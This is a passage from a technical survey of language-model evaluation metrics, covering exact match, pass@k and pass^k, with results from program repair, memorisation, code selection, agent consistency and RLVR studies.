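Greedy decoding would return this reference at every length, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most likely choice. Search becomes harder when the reference contains less likely tokens. Suppose an output has ten decision points, each with options of probability 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference takes the less likely option at three of them. The 56 outputs that take it at fewer than three points are all more probable than the reference, so a beam of width 50 cannot return the reference. Ten random samples would include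 it about 2% of the time. With only three decision points, there would be eight possible outputs, and a beam of width 8 would return all of them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use a related counting argument to show which long texts a beam can still recover. If a 50-token text has a total probability of at least 0.001, its tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.87. Any token other than the most likely one at its step has a probability of at most 0.5, so the text can contain at most nine such tokens. The text therefore stays near the top of the ranking at almost every step, and a beam of moderate width is likely to keep it.

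### Program repair: exact match by beam width

Automated program repair has long relied on exact match because large collections of bug fixes usually come without tests. As Zhong, Ge and colleagues (2022) describe in *Neural Program Repair*, a candidate then counts as correct if it is identical to the human-written fix, and the score is the share of bugs with a match among the top K candidates.

Tufano (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, trained networks to translate a buggy Java method into the fixed one and varied the beam width from 1 to 50. Small methods had fewer than 50 tokens, and medium methods had 50 to 100. The table gives the share of bugs for which the list contained the developer's exact fix:

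| Beam width | Small methods | Medium methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 36.3% | 17.8% |
| 25 | 45.1% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 28.6% |

Both columns rise steeply and then flatten. The longer methods score lower at every width, as expected from the length argument. Tufano suggests another reason, which is that a longer method has more places where a change might be needed. On CodRep, a separate collection of fixes, the network for small methods rose from 2.1% to 26.7% over the same range of widths.

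The share of syntactically valid outputs for small methods also fell, from 99% at beam width 1 to 82% at width 50. EM@k still rose, because invalid outputs in the list do not lower it.

Shortening the output can make matching easier. *SequenceR* (Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues, 2019) predicted only the corrected line, which had a median length of 6 tokens, instead of the whole method. With a beam width of 50, it matched 950 of 4,711 fixes (20.2%). On the 1,116 bugs in methods of under 100 tokens, it matched 30.8%, against 14.1% for Tufano's approach. SequenceR also had more context and could copy rare names from the input, so output length explains at most part of the difference. When only the beam width changed, a stripped-down version matched 55 fixes at width 1 and 206 at width 50. *SeqTrans* (Chi, Qu and colleagues, 2020) later reported 23.3% at width 50 for single-statement fixes to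 security vulnerabilities.

Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues also ran SequenceR on 75 one-line bugs from Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs with tests. It produced 2,321 candidate patches, of which 761 compiled and 61 passed all the tests. Manual inspection showed that only 18 of the 61 were equivalent to the developer's fix. Repair researchers call a patch that passes the tests "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that is also equivalent to the developer's (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair*). A score based on tests alone would have credited SequenceR with fixing 19 bugs, but only 14 had a correct patch. Exact match makes the opposite error and would reject one of SequenceR's correct patches, which differed from the developer's only by extra parentheses.

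Some researchers therefore combine the two criteria. In *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2022) used beam search to generate 200 candidates per bug with their system, RewardRepair. They counted a bug as fixed if a patch was identical to the developer's or if at least two of the researchers judged it correct. Their results are not pure EM@200, so comparing them with Tufano's percentages would be misleading.

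Ye and colleagues also show why ordinary training, which penalises each token that differs from the reference, suits exact match better than it suits tests. In one Defects4J bug the developer wrote `-0.5 * dim`. The equivalent `-dim / 2d` received a penalty of 0.42, while `-d * dim`, which does not compile because `d` is undefined, received only 0.12. When Ye and colleagues added rewards for compiling and passing tests, the number of bugs fixed across four benchmarks rose modestly, from 193 to 207, under a criterion that accepts equivalent patches as well as exact matches.

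### Measuring memorised text

Researchers who study memorisation use exact match to test whether a model will reproduce passages from its training data. They usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, generate the next 50 with greedy decoding, and check whether those are identical to the original. This test is a form of EM@1, and it misses passages that the model would often reproduce under random sampling.

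Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B in which every token of the continuation was the most probable one except the 37th, which was the second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong 37th token, and its output never returned to the passage. Sampling each token from the 40 most probable at T = 1 reproduced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

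They then measured 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of Pythia's training data. Their measure, probabilistic extraction, uses the random-draw formula but counts a passage only if its chance of appearing at least once in k draws reaches a chosen level. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages, while repeated draws could reproduce at most 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even unlimited draws can't reproduce every passage, because a passage that needs a token outside the top 40 has q = 0.

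Greedy decoding can also overstate what a user will see in a few attempts, because random draws may rarely reproduce the greedy output. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 draws to match its greedy rate when a passage counted only if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing, and more than 169 when the required chance was 99.9%. The two methods can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under repeated draws at every k.

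Averages over passages can hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated q for overlapping 50-token passages throughout 200 books. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with q of at least 1% covered 90.9% of the first *Harry Potter* book but only 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. A passage with q = 1% has a 63% chance of being reproduced at least once in 100 draws.

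The formula also gives answers for values of k too large for anyone to use. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) consider a passage with q = 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ draws, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore propose calling a memorised passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

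### Normalising strings before comparing them

Evaluators often normalise the output and the reference before comparing them, for example by removing extra spaces or converting to lower case. The effective q is then the total probability of all outputs that match the reference after normalisation. In the opening example, if four of the other nine correct programs differ from the reference only in spacing, removing spaces raises q from 0.03 to 0.15 and EM@10 from 0.26 to 0.80. If normalisation made all ten programs identical, EM@10 would equal pass@10.

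Tufano's networks read and wrote heavily normalised code, in which placeholders such as `VAR_1` replaced most names, so the networks did not have to reproduce the developer's variable names. A given score is easier to reach on such code than on the original text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much a strict comparison can miss by giving OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the continuations exactly. With a beam search of width 20, they found that 1.42% had an exact-match probability of at least 0.001. Including outputs within five token edits of the original raised this to 2.57%. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B produced a near match with probability 0.78, but the probability of the exact text was below 0.001. The near matches typically differed from the original by a space after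 a dash.

Normalisation also affects what k means for a ranked list. If it makes several entries identical, an evaluator can count each as a separate output or merge them and fill the list with later entries. Merging never lowers the score at any k, because each distinct answer keeps its rank or moves up.

### Final answers and lucky guesses

On mathematics benchmarks, evaluators usually let the model reason freely and compare only its final answer with the reference. The probability of success is then the total probability of all the reasoning that ends in the right answer. There are too many possible lines of reasoning to list, so evaluators have to estimate this probability by sampling, as they do for pass@k. Because the reasoning doesn't have to match the reference, extra tokens alone no longer make a match less likely. But a final answer is often a single number, which a model can reach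 by mistake or by guessing.

Repeated draws magnify guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right with probability 1 in 1,000. In 256 independent draws, at least one such guess succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23. A model that can narrow the answer down before guessing does much better:

| Chance per guess | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
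| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 4 (multiple choice) | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If a model can solve 60% of AIME problems and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score at k = 256 is 69%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses every answer at random has an expected score of 99% at k = 16.

Memorisation studies offer indirect evidence that short targets are more likely to be matched by chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared OLMo 2 32B's greedy continuations of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with its continuations of 5,000 passages written after its training ended. For 10-token continuations, the exact-match rate on the training passages was 7.54%, and they estimated that predictability alone would produce a rate of 1.84%. For 50-token continuations, the figures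 were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 10-token test produced many more matches, but predictability could account for about a quarter of them, compared with about a twentieth at 50 tokens.

More draws also produce more accidental matches. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 2.8B, almost no emails from outside the training data had a 10% chance of being reproduced until k passed 50,000. Even at very large k, fewer than 1% of them did, compared with more than 5% of training passages. A fifty-token text, unlike a three-digit answer, is therefore hard to match by chance even with an enormous number of draws.

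Evaluators could estimate the effect of blind guessing by scoring the same outputs against the answers to other problems, where any match would be accidental. This would not detect the more serious case, where faulty reasoning leads to a small set of plausible answers that includes the right one. To detect that, someone has to read the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did by hand in 2025 for some rarely solved problems.

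## What does a high score at large k say when only one answer is used?

Pass@k gives credit if any of the k outputs is correct, but a person who asks for a program usually wants just one. Chen and colleagues therefore describe pass@k as the accuracy of an oracle that picks the best of k outputs because it already knows the unit tests. For any method of choosing one output from k,

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{pass@}k \times \Pr(\text{the chosen output is correct} \mid \text{at least one is correct})$$

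Oracle selection makes the second factor 1. Random selection gives an accuracy of pass@1 for every k, because a random pick from k independent draws is no better than a single draw. Practical methods usually fall between the two.

### When a user has an oracle

In formal theorem proving, the proof checker is an oracle that anyone can run on every attempt. An accepted proof is correct, so pass@k is the success rate a user would get from k attempts. The user can stop at the first accepted proof. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.17, the first success takes about six attempts on average, even if the budget allows 100.

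A developer who writes thorough tests before asking for the code has something close to an oracle. Most test suites are less thorough, so a program that passes can still be wrong, as with SequenceR's patches.

In other settings there are no tests to run. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where the user has typed half a function. Showing 100 suggestions would overwhelm the user, so the tool has to choose one.

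### Choosing by probability

A tool without tests can still use the model's own probabilities to choose an answer. Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions, at T = 0.8. One output per problem solved 37.7% of HumanEval. Choosing the output with the highest mean log-probability per token from 100 solved 44.5%, and choosing with the hidden tests solved 77.5%. Choosing by log-probability closed only about a sixth of the gap between one output and choosing with the hidden tests. On problems where at least one of the 100 outputs was correct, it chose a correct one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a random pick.

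Choosing an output by the sum of its log-probabilities instead of the mean could do slightly worse than picking at random. This is probably because the sum favours short outputs, as beam search does without length normalisation.

Even choosing the output with the highest mean log-probability may improve little on greedy decoding, which also favours probable text. Li and colleagues chose among their 50 outputs from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct by length-normalised likelihood, which gives the same ranking as the mean log-probability. This solved 38.7% of HumanEval+ problems, slightly less than greedy decoding (39.0%).

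### Choosing by running the programs

Li and colleagues got much closer to the oracle by executing the outputs. They used two methods, separately and together. The first runs each program on the few public tests that come with the problem and discards those that fail. The second is an agreement vote, which runs all the programs on the same inputs and chooses the one whose results match those of the most other programs. The vote needs test inputs but not the expected answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the chosen program:

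| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 30.2 | 41.9 | 13.3 |
| Highest likelihood | 38.7 | 42.6 | 16.3 |
| Agreement vote | 49.5 | 57.8 | 23.7 |
| Public tests | 59.7 | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Public tests, then vote | 70.1 | 69.3 | 38.7 |
| Oracle (pass@50) | 76.2 | 72.0 | 44.1 |

Public tests followed by a vote closed between 82% and 91% of the gap between a random pick and the oracle. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the vote used the inputs of the hidden grading tests, which a real user would not have. But the vote reached its best performance with about 20 inputs per problem on HumanEval+ and 5 on MBPP+, and a user could plausibly write that many.

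The vote can fail on hard problems. Suppose 10% of outputs are correct and the other 90% all make the same mistake. Fifty draws include a correct program with probability 0.995, but the vote will almost always choose the mistake. If the wrong programs instead make many different mistakes, the correct ones can win with 10%. More outputs therefore help the vote only when correct behaviour is the most common kind, while they help pass@k whenever p_i is above zero. Public tests can remove a common mistake before the vote. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved only moderately with more outputs when they used the vote alone, but kept rising and stayed close to the oracle when they also used the public tests.

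When a problem comes without tests, a model can write its own. Li and colleagues cite several systems that do this but do not evaluate them. These tests can have the same weakness as the vote, because a model that misreads the task may write tests that its own incorrect programs pass.

### The best temperature for a real selector

Raising the temperature usually raises pass@k at large k, but it also leaves more wrong outputs for a selector to sort through. Li and colleagues measured both effects on LiveCodeBench by drawing 50 outputs at T = 0.8 and again at T = 1.2. The selector in this table is the combination of public tests and the vote:

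| Model | One output | Selector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 17.4 → 15.9 | 35.7 → 40.6 | 46.8 → 50.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 19.9 → 17.5 | 43.1 → 41.9 | 52.5 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite | 36.1 → 35.4 | 57.8 → 58.7 | 63.1 → 68.2 |

For DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite, the oracle gained 5.1 points and the selector gained only 0.9. For DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, the selector did worse at the higher temperature, but the loss was only about three of the 283 problems and could be noise.

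When results for the same three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are included, where CodeLlama's higher temperature was 1.6, the oracle improved in all nine cases and the selector in eight. The average gains were 3.8 points for the oracle and 2.8 for the selector. A temperature tuned for pass@k is therefore a reasonable starting point for users who have public tests and can run code, but a poor choice for those who take a single output, because accuracy at k = 1 fell or stayed the same in every case.

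### The chance that all k outputs succeed

Retrying can't always undo a failure, for example when a customer-service agent refunds the wrong order. Pass^k, which requires all k runs to succeed, suits such cases. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.8, at least one of five runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997, and all five succeed with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent.

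The unbiased estimator of pass^k for one task counts the groups of k runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of three successes in five runs. Every group of three runs includes at least one success, so the pass@3 estimate is 100%. All three runs succeed in only one of the ten possible groups, so the pass^3 estimate is 10%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier runs must not change the environment for later ones. If an agent deletes a file and nobody restores it, the task is different in the next run.

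The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks where some of the k runs succeed and others fail. Like pass@k, this share depends on how success probabilities are spread across tasks as well as on their average. If one agent has a 0.8 chance of solving each task on any run, its pass@5 is 0.9997 and its pass^5 is 0.33. If another agent always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both of its scores are 0.8. A user who knows which tasks the second agent can solve can rely on it for those, while the first agent may fail on any task.

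### What agent evaluations found in 2026

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for agentic coding, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same success probability, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%, so the tasks differ widely in difficulty for this model. Chance still matters a great deal, since the model solved about 37% of tasks in some of the five runs but not all.

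Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this inconsistency. If greedy decoding were deterministic, all k runs would agree and pass^k would equal pass@k, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which token has the highest probability. Small early differences between an agent's runs then grow as it works. In two runs at T = 0 on the same Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average score in a simple agent framework from 31.4% to 20.4%.

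Other evaluations found similar drops with stronger models. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, tested agents on 284 tasks that involve answering questions about code, writing tests and restructuring programs. Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, used 101 bug fixes in the programming language of a Microsoft business system. The table shows the average score for a single run and the share of tasks on which every run succeeded:

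| Source | Agent | k | One run | All k runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 3 | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 3 | 31.6% | 14.4% |
| Sun and Hansen | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 5 | 68.5% | 49.5% |
| Sun and Hansen | GPT-5.2-Codex in GitHub Copilot | 5 | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Sun and Hansen | Opus 4.5 in GitHub Copilot | 5 | 59.8% | 38.6% |

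The last two agents are one point apart on a single run and eleven points apart over five runs. They ran on slightly different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is approximate. Sun and Hansen leave out pass@k because they think engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than about whether one of many retries succeeds.

The two measures can also improve together. On 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, the debugging agent in *SWE-Doctor* (2026) solved 70% in at least one of five runs and 40% in all five. A simpler agent using the same model solved 58% and 24%.

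On easy tasks, pass^k can separate models that have similar pass@k scores. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran each model five times on 467 tasks that require long sequences of calls to online services. Pass@5 scores ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, but scores on pass^5, which requires all five runs to succeed, ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Smaller models lost the most. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell 26.3 points from pass@1 to pass^5, compared with 1.8 to 3.8 points for the frontier models.

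*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found instead that consistency often fell as models got larger and that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy. The two findings may be compatible. A model that solves nearly every task has little room for mixed results, so the small drops for frontier models in *APIFlow-Bench* could partly reflect easy tasks.

Jiang and colleagues call their metric "reliability@k", but it is pass@k computed correctly over whole runs. It therefore rises with k, while pass^k falls.

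### Correct and secure

Unit tests can also miss properties that matter to the user, such as security. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed secure-pass@k, which counts an output only if it passes both the unit tests and a security check. It uses the pass@k estimator, with c as the number of outputs that pass both. The benchmark has 91 prompts that invite common vulnerabilities, such as letting a user's input run as a database command. An output counts as secure if neither of two code analysis tools, CodeQL and Sonar, finds a vulnerability.

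Fu and colleagues compared nucleus sampling with beam sampling, a randomised beam search that samples which partial outputs to keep instead of always keeping the most probable. They reported results only for k = 1. Each cell gives nucleus sampling first and beam sampling second:

| Model | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Security of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 49.9 → 61.4 | 26.1 → 33.8 | 40.9 → 37.3 |
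| Llama3-8B | 74.4 → 82.2 | 46.5 → 49.9 | 57.9 → 50.4 |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 78.8 → 80.7 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 56.1 → 47.4 |

Beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 for six of the seven open models and left DeepseekCoder's almost unchanged. The gains came from producing correct code more often. The chance that a correct output is also secure, which Fu and colleagues call secure@1pass (last column), fell for all seven models. A plausible reason is that the most probable way to write a function is often a common but unsafe one.

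Fu and colleagues got larger gains by requiring the search to include or avoid certain phrases, such as the name of a safe library function. This raised CodeGen's secure-pass@1 to 51.3%, but someone had to write the constraints for each prompt by hand.

A high score at large k can hide how often the code is insecure if the user can check only for correctness. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct and 40% of the correct ones are secure. Pass@10 is then 0.9999 and secure-pass@10 is 0.94, but a user who takes the first program that passes the tests gets a secure one only 40% of the time. The user would also need a reliable security check to reach 0.94.

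The score also depends on how strict that check is. Jiang and colleagues tested three agents on ten tasks, half of them designed to tempt the agent into writing unsafe code. Adding a security requirement did not change any agent's score. Their scanner looked for seven dangerous patterns, but a program could contain one and still pass.

When the check detects harmful behaviour instead of correct answers, a curve that rises with k measures risk, because even one harmful output can cause damage.

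## Why can two models swap places as k grows?

Two pass@k curves cross when one model solves a few problems reliably and the other has a small chance of solving each of many. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. A narrow model solves 60 of them with probability 0.7 per output, and a broad model solves 90 with probability 0.1 per output. Neither model ever solves its remaining problems.

| k | Narrow model | Broad model |
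|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The narrow model leads up to k = 10 and trails from k = 11. If the broad model's chance were 0.01 per output instead of 0.1, it would not take the lead until k = 110, and an evaluator who stopped at 100 would not see the change.

The curves for a single problem cannot cross, because the model with the higher success probability has the higher 1 − (1 − p)^k at every k. For a crossing, each model has to be better than the other on at least one problem. If models X and Y have success probabilities x_i and y_i, the gap between them is

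$$\text{pass@}k(X) - \text{pass@}k(Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-y_i)^k - (1-x_i)^k\right]$$

At k = 1, the gap between the two models' expected pass@k scores is the difference between their average success probabilities. As k grows, problems that both models often solve are the first to stop contributing to the gap, so which model leads comes to depend on problems that at least one of them rarely solves.

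### Base models against their trained versions

The best-known swaps come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model generates several outputs for each problem and a program checks the final answer or runs unit tests. Training then makes the correct outputs more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k at large k to test whether this training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

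For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that another group had trained on GSM8K and MATH using GRPO. This algorithm rewards each output according to how it compares with the others in its group. They drew all outputs at T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens, with n = 128 outputs per problem on the easier benchmarks and n = 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions.

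The trained models led at small k, but the base models passed them on all six mathematics benchmarks, usually after tens or hundreds of outputs. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Two models with stronger training started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on code and on mathematics problems with images.

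Part of the trained model's lead at small k probably comes from formatting. Yue and colleagues put no worked examples in the prompt, and the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical outputs. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for their October 2026 study, the share of training outputs without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. If such errors turn 40% of a base model's successes into failures, its chance of solving a problem in one attempt might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. That is a large loss at k = 1, but at k = 16 the model still solves the problem almost every time.

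Yue and colleagues also followed pass@k during training. They split a set of olympiad-level problems called Omni-MATH into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The scores are percentages:

| Training step | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 | Training-set pass@1 | Training-set pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
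| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

In the first 150 training steps, test pass@1 rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by only 0.8. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Pass@256 fell even on the training problems.

The size of the loss therefore depends on when training stops. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, using GRPO's scores from step 150. Three of the six had a pass@256 between 0.1 and 0.6 points above the base model's on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six were slightly above it on MATH-500. These differences amount to a few problems, so at that stage the curves had met but not clearly crossed.

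### Did the base model really solve those problems?

More attempts give a model more chances to guess the final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with a success rate above 0 but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25.

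For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Base for answers without reasoning and dropped every problem it got right in at least one attempt but under 5% of them. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. Among the hardest solved problems, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

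Lucky guesses therefore seem about as common for both models, though the counts are small, so they are unlikely to explain the crossing. The results on code support this, since a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If the models were equally good, a four-to-none split in either direction would still occur one time in eight, so the evidence comes from the agreement across benchmarks. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

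The distribution of success rates on Minerva changed as the narrow and broad models would suggest. After training, more problems had success rates near 1 and fewer had rates around 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of exactly 0.

Their last test used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's outputs had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own most probable outputs. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. Two problems are weak evidence for this, and the average can hide a few improbable tokens that make the whole output very unlikely. If five tokens in a 1,000-token output each have probability 0.001 instead of 1, perplexity rises by only 3.5%, but the output becomes 10¹⁵ times less probable.

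Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's reasoning capacity remains the upper limit. They use pass@k to locate that limit, not to measure practical usefulness. That limit depends on the number of attempts allowed, since, as they acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually include a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Here, a model "can solve" a problem if it does so within a few hundred attempts at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95.

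### The same model at half the temperature

A serious objection to this conclusion is that the models used the same temperature. Training can change both which problems a model can solve and how sharp its probabilities are, and this comparison mixes the two effects.

Doubling every raw score that a model produces has the same effect as halving its temperature, because the softmax divides the raw scores by T. On the earlier two-problem benchmark, the model takes the correct route with probability 0.8 on problem A and 0.1 on problem B. Doubling its raw scores while keeping T = 1 raises pass@1 from 0.450 to 0.477 but lowers pass@10 from 0.826 to 0.558.

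The doubled model scores higher than the original at k = 1 and lower at k = 10, like a model after RLVR. Raising its temperature to 2 restores the original curve exactly, so these scores alone don't show that its abilities have narrowed.

Nucleus sampling can make the difference look even more like lost ability. With T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.95, the original model takes the correct route on B with probability 0.06 and almost always solves B within 100 attempts. The doubled model gives the wrong route on B a probability of 0.996 before truncation, so nucleus sampling keeps only that route and the model never solves B. On A, nucleus sampling keeps only the correct route, so the doubled model always succeeds. A histogram of success rates would show one problem moving to 1 and another to 0, the same kind of change that Yue and colleagues found on Minerva.

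### Matching the entropy

Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at T = 0.6. On AMC 2023 this took T = 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly over its results at T = 0.6 but remained below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the narrowing but does not fully explain it.

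If training had only multiplied the raw scores by a constant, matching the entropy would have made the two curves identical. A gap remained, so training did more to Qwen2.5-7B than rescale its scores.

This reply doesn't rule out a weaker form of the objection. Two models can have the same average entropy even if one mainly varies its method and the other its wording, and only variety in method helps much at large k. The temperature that matches the models' entropy also may not be the one that gives the trained model its best pass@256. However, Yue and colleagues report that above T = 1 the base model got worse while the trained model stayed fairly stable, which makes it less likely that a much higher temperature would let the trained model catch up.

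Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature at k = 256. Their trained Qwen3-4B did best at T = 0.6, where it solved 61.4% of the 120 AIME problems. The base model, which they tested only at T = 0.6, solved 61.6%. For this pair, the trained model's early lead disappears by k = 256, but the order does not clearly reverse.

### What greedy decoding can show

Greedy accuracy is immune to the temperature problem, because multiplying all raw scores by a positive constant never changes which token comes first. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, make this point in a September paper on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. They added a penalty on entropy to the usual training objective, which makes the model's probabilities sharper. They then measured accuracy with greedy decoding and with sampling at T = 0.8 without truncation.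 The table gives accuracy in percent without the penalty and with the best penalty strength:

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | One sample at T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.1 → 58.2 | 38.3 → 57.3 |
| MBPP | 52.7 → 57.1 | 42.2 → 52.4 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 47.2 | 37.0 → 46.8 |

The gains with sampling are about twice as large. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected this because the penalty is meant to move probability away from wrong answers, and greedy decoding reflects that shift only when the top token changes. But they note that a lower effective temperature would produce the same pattern, so they use the greedy figures as their main results. Uniform sharpening cannot raise greedy accuracy, but greedy decoding gives only one distinct output, so it cannot show which model would lead at k = 256.

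Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR-trained version ranked different tokens first at about 4% of positions. Uniform sharpening would not have changed which token ranked first.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much those few positions matter. Their hybrid decoder runs the base model and the trained model on the same partial output. If both rank the same token first, it samples the next token from the base model at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95. Otherwise, it takes the trained model's top token. With 16 outputs per problem, this raised pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

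For larger k, they drew 512 outputs per problem from the base and trained models and 256 from the hybrid:

| Decoder | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The hybrid keeps nearly all of the trained model's advantage at k = 1 and scores highest at k = 256. There it leads the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7). The lead over the base model is less certain because its interval includes zero. With Qwen3-8B, pass@256 was 68.3% for the base model, 66.8% for the trained model and 72.5% for the hybrid.

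Choosing one of the two models at random for each output does not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues generated each output entirely with the trained model with probability 0.92 and entirely with the base model otherwise, so about 20 of 256 attempts came from the base model. This matched the hybrid's pass@1 (19.0%), but pass@256 was 61.5%, no better than either model alone.

One AIME problem shows how a single token borrowed from the trained model can help. It asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the solutions form two families of 51 and 67 pairs. One hybrid output had already reached the total of 118, and the base model's top token would have started a new section. The hybrid used the trained model's token, "Wait", instead. It then checked for overlap, found one pair in both families and arrived at the correct 117. The base model failed this problem in all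 16 attempts, and the hybrid solved it in 10.

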